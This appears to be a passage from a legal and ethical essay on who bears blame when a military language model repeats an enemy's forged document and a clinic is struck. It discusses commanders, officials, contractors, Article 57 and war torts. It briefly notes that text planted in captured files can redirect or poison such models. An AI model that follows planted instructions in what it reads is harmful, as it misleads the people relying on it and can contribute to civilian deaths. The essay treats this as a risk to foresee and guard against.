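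The commander's blame depends mainly on what he read in the intelligence report. If it described the building as a "confirmed command post" and gave no sources, he was entitled to rely on his staff to some extent, unless he knew how little they checked. If it stated that the claim rested on one captured document, and he could have had a drone watch the building for an hour but didn't, he was negligent. If someone told him the building might be a clinic and he chose to accept that risk, he was reckless.

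The official who approved the system for targeting may never have heard of the town, but his decision affected every building in the war zone. If a red team had told him that the model repeated nine out of ten forgeries, and he approved it anyway without adding checks, he is probably more to blame than the analyst, because he knew more and had months to think. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army officer, has proposed a "procurement responsibility" that would hold such people accountable for foreseeable failures in the review of a weapon. If the official commissioned good tests and hired enough staff to open the documents, he may not be to blame at all.

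The state has knowledge or guilt only through the people who act for it, because it has no mind of its own. Its main responsibilities are to set the rules, find out what happened and pay compensation.

### How warnings make a deception foreseeable

Armies have always had to expect forged orders. More recently, they have learned that a language model may repeat one as fact, in confident prose. Published warnings have made this risk steadily harder to overlook.

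| Date | Warning | What an army could foresee afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Greshake and colleagues showed that text in a document can redirect a model | A captured file may contain orders for the model |
| 2024 | Zou and colleagues got models to repeat planted falsehoods from collections of millions of texts | A few forgeries may decide an answer |
| May 2025 | The NSA and its partners advised organisations to record the source of their data | Losing source labels makes tampering harder to find |
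| April 2026 | Hershkovitz named captured files as a way to poison classified systems | An enemy may use the very route taken in the clinic case |
| September 2026 | CNN reported that a chatbot's false answer had nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship | Commanders may mistake a model's answer for finished intelligence |

If the strike had happened in early 2023, the official could have said that nobody had shown that planted text could do this. By late 2026 he couldn't, even if he had read none of these warnings, because keeping up with known weaknesses was part of his job. But nobody expects an analyst on a night shift to read security research, so his superiors had to turn the warnings into a rule he could follow.

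A warning also has to be specific enough to act on. A label such as "single source, captured, unverified" gives an analyst a reason to doubt a particular summary. A general banner that AI can make mistakes appears above every summary, true or false, so it doesn't help the analyst decide which ones to doubt.

Foreseeing a danger makes someone negligent only if he could reasonably have done something about it. Learned Hand, an American judge, proposed a test for this in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A person is negligent if he skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

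B < P × L

The test can be applied roughly to opening the document behind each target. At five minutes each, checking 1,000 targets takes about 83 hours. Suppose forgeries would otherwise cause five wrong strikes among those targets, each killing four people, and opening the documents exposes half of the forgeries. The checks then save ten lives (2.5 × 4), or one for about every eight hours of work. If forgeries were a hundred times rarer, saving one life would take about 830 hours, or five months of one person's work, and few people would call even that unreasonable.

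The calculation leaves out delay. A real brigade headquarters may move within hours, and if it escapes, it may direct attacks that kill other people. A five-minute delay will seldom let it escape, but waiting a day for a drone might.

### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I turns part of this into law. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and isn't specially protected, as medical facilities are. They must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts that it must take feasible precautions.

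Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, explains that this duty requires an army to make systematic use of the best means reasonably available to it, but not to be right or to own the most advanced sensors. If there is doubt, the army must get more information before attacking, and bombing on mere suspicion breaks the law. If time passes between the decision and the attack, it must also check that nothing has changed. In the clinic case, an unused drone and an unsearched list of clinics would both count against the army.

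There is no agreed percentage of certainty that a commander must reach before attacking. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold and say a commander must weigh his uncertainty together with what is at stake. On their approach, he could reasonably act on weaker evidence against a launcher about to fire on a city than against an office that has been quiet for a week.

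Courts are supposed to judge a commander by what he could reasonably have known at the time. The best-known precedent is the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him. An American military tribunal acquitted him of the charge concerning this destruction because it accepted that the danger had looked real to him. This rule protects a commander deceived by a clever forger, unless he could have learned the truth by asking his staff.

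Quéguiner also writes that the chain of decisions has as many levels of liability as it has links. Intelligence services are responsible if their information is unreliable, and commanders are responsible if they misuse reliable information through incompetence or negligence. He was writing about human intelligence staff. A model can't be liable, so when one replaces a person in the chain, the people who chose and supervised it have to take on that person's liability. The duty to verify in Article 57 falls on those who plan or decide on attacks, which probably includes an analyst who prepares a target file but not a distant developer.

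A competent enemy forger would not say that the supposed headquarters is in a clinic, because a medical facility normally keeps its protection until it is used to harm the enemy and has ignored a warning. If the forged order had mentioned the clinic, the commander would normally have had to warn the staff before attacking, and they could have shown that the headquarters wasn't there.

### Why a careless strike may not be a crime

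A violation of Article 57 isn't necessarily a war crime. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that a commander or programmer who contributed to an unlawful attack is criminally liable only if he acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. The commander in the clinic case intended to hit a headquarters. If he honestly believed it was there, he didn't intend to attack a clinic, however careless he was.

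International courts differ on whether recklessness is enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it was, but judges at the International Criminal Court have generally read that court's statute as requiring more. A commander who attacked a building knowing it might be a clinic could therefore be guilty before the tribunal but not before the International Criminal Court. Ordinary negligence is usually a matter for military discipline.

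In October 2015, a US aircraft attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after its crew mistook the building for one held by the Taliban. Forty-two people died. The US military's investigation found that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict, but concluded that the attack wasn't a war crime because nobody knew the building was a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative punishments and none faced criminal charges.

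Some critics want negligent killing in war to be a crime too, and a few countries' laws allow such prosecutions. The usual objection is that war involves so many hurried decisions that almost every commander would be guilty of something, so prosecutors would pick their cases for political reasons. A narrower offence of gross negligence might avoid this, but it would still require a state willing to prosecute its own officers.

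Human Rights Watch (2015) explains that under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is responsible for failing to stop or punish a subordinate's crime only if he knew or ought to have known about it. This is much narrower than the common view that a commander is responsible for everything his unit does. A machine can't commit the underlying crime because it has no guilty mind, and an analyst who was merely careless hasn't committed one either. The commander could still be guilty because of his own order, but this doctrine doesn't make him guilty of his staff's honest mistakes.

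Command responsibility would apply if the analyst had recognised the clinic and nominated it as a target anyway. A superior who learned of this afterwards and did nothing could be liable. Under the Yugoslav tribunal's test, a superior also had reason to know if he received information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. A test report showing that the model repeats forgeries is alarming, but it is a warning about errors rather than crimes by subordinates.

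### What the state owes

A state can be responsible even if no one is convicted. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A Hague convention of 1907, which binds the United States, contains much the same rule. The state can't avoid responsibility by showing that each official did only a small part of the work.

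The state's responsibility depends on a violation, however. If the army in the clinic case did everything feasible and the forger still deceived it, the state may owe nothing. Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake about a target breaks the law at all. The claim also normally belongs to the victims' government, whose own officer may have forged the order.

States sometimes pay without admitting fault, and the amounts depend more on diplomacy than on the loss. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with a highly automated air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. After its 2015 airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, it offered $6,000 for each person killed.

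### How blame settles on the last person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes human operators of automated systems as "moral crumple zones". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its designers. In the clinic case, investigators will find the commander first because his name is on the approval. The decision to hide source labels is in a software change that nobody outside the contractor's office has read.

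In 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, the US struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military supply agency. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslav tribunal thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them the wrong information. It also cleared the aircrew, who had been given the wrong target. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six. When a language model contributes to the intelligence, everyone involved can also blame its output.

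Secrecy makes it hard to tell these cases apart. The Pentagon, for example, still hasn't published its findings on Minab. If outsiders can't see the model's inputs or what the commander was told, they can't tell whether he was negligent or blameless. Calling this a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described would be misleading, because someone may well be to blame and the state may be withholding the evidence.

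Contracts determine who pays, but not who is to blame. Commercial software licences often disclaim promises of accuracy and limit the supplier's liability. Matthias thinks that a manual transfers responsibility to the operator, but that a manufacturer can still be responsible if it doesn't properly advertise the dangers. Sparrow likewise says that buyers take on the risks a manufacturer has disclosed. This is fair only if the buyer can act on the disclosure. A supplier who advertises 1,000 strikes planned in four hours, and writes "verify every output" in the manual, knows that the customer can't verify every output at that speed.

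Victims could also sue the companies. Rethinking SLIC, a blog on liability for international crimes, points out that negligence claims don't require the guilty state of mind that criminal convictions do. American law makes such claims difficult, though. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a military contractor can often escape liability for a design if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. In 1992, a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by families of the Iranian airliner's victims against the United States and the makers of the ship's air-defence system, because the case arose from combat. The government can also agree to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work. No liability clause from the Pentagon's contracts for language models appears to be public.

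### War torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which someone must pay, even if it is not a crime. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) proposes that states should have to pay for civilian harm in armed conflict even if the act that caused it was lawful. Crootof argues that nobody is currently liable for lawful but unintended harm. Under her proposal, the families of the clinic's patients could claim compensation without proving that any official was careless, and the state would have a financial reason to prevent the next mistake.

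That incentive grows with the size of the payments. In the calculation for Hand's test, opening the documents took 83 hours a day and saved ten lives a day. At $100 an hour, the work would cost about $8,300 a day. The state would save $60,000 a day if it paid the Kunduz rate of $6,000 for each death, and $10 million if it paid $1 million. If forgeries were a hundred times rarer, the daily saving would be $600 at the Kunduz rate, which is less than the cost of checking, but $100,000 at the higher rate. Small payments may therefore comfort a family without leading an army to check its documents.

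Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, considers how to set up a war torts system. Claims could go to an international tribunal, a claims commission, a victims' fund, domestic courts or a mix of these. The designers would also have to decide who can claim, what counts as causing the harm and which defences a state can raise. Governments already create special bodies for particular wars, such as the proposed claims commission for Ukraine, but she notes that these help only specific, politically popular groups of victims.

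One objection is that a rich state could treat payment as permission to kill. Crootof answers that war torts would exist alongside war crimes, so a commander who meant to kill the patients would still face prosecution. Another objection is that powerful states won't agree to the system. Their record of voluntary payments gives only slight reason for optimism, and they may prefer to choose when they pay and how much.

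If a state must pay whenever it bombs a clinic, an enemy can plant a forged order that leads to a bombing and make the state pay for it. The rule could let the state recover the money from the forger's government, but the state would first have to prove who wrote the forgery. Excusing a state that had been deceived would leave the victims' families with nothing and encourage armies to claim deception after every mistake. It seems better to pay the families first and let the two governments argue afterwards over who should bear the cost.

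### Records that investigators can use

All of these schemes need evidence. A law could require armed forces to save the model's version, the question, every passage the model read, each passage's source label, and a record of which documents the staff opened before a strike. This would take little storage. If the model reads 50 passages of 2,000 characters for each target, 1,000 targets a day produce about 100 megabytes daily, and a year of it fits on a cheap memory card.

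An investigator using such a log would still tend to blame the analyst and the commander, because it records their clicks. To judge the official and the contractor, the investigator also needs the test results they saw, the warnings they received, and their decisions about labels, staffing and pace.

Armed forces have reasonable objections to logging. A stolen log would show an enemy which of its forgeries had worked. Analysts who know the system records them may open every document without reading it, or attach so many caveats that commanders ignore them all. Civil aviation deals with a similar problem by separating accident investigations, which are meant only to prevent another crash, from proceedings about blame. Armed forces could do the same, though the families of the dead would still need the proceedings about blame.

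The people judging an attack may never see a secret log. Independent investigators with security clearances could read it and publish their conclusions without the intelligence behind them. If a state refuses them access, a court can let victims rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence. The International Court of Justice allowed this in a 1949 case about British warships that had struck mines in Albanian waters, because Albania controlled the place where the evidence was. A state that fires a missile and keeps the only record of its reasons is in a comparable position, although no court appears to have applied the rule to a targeting system.
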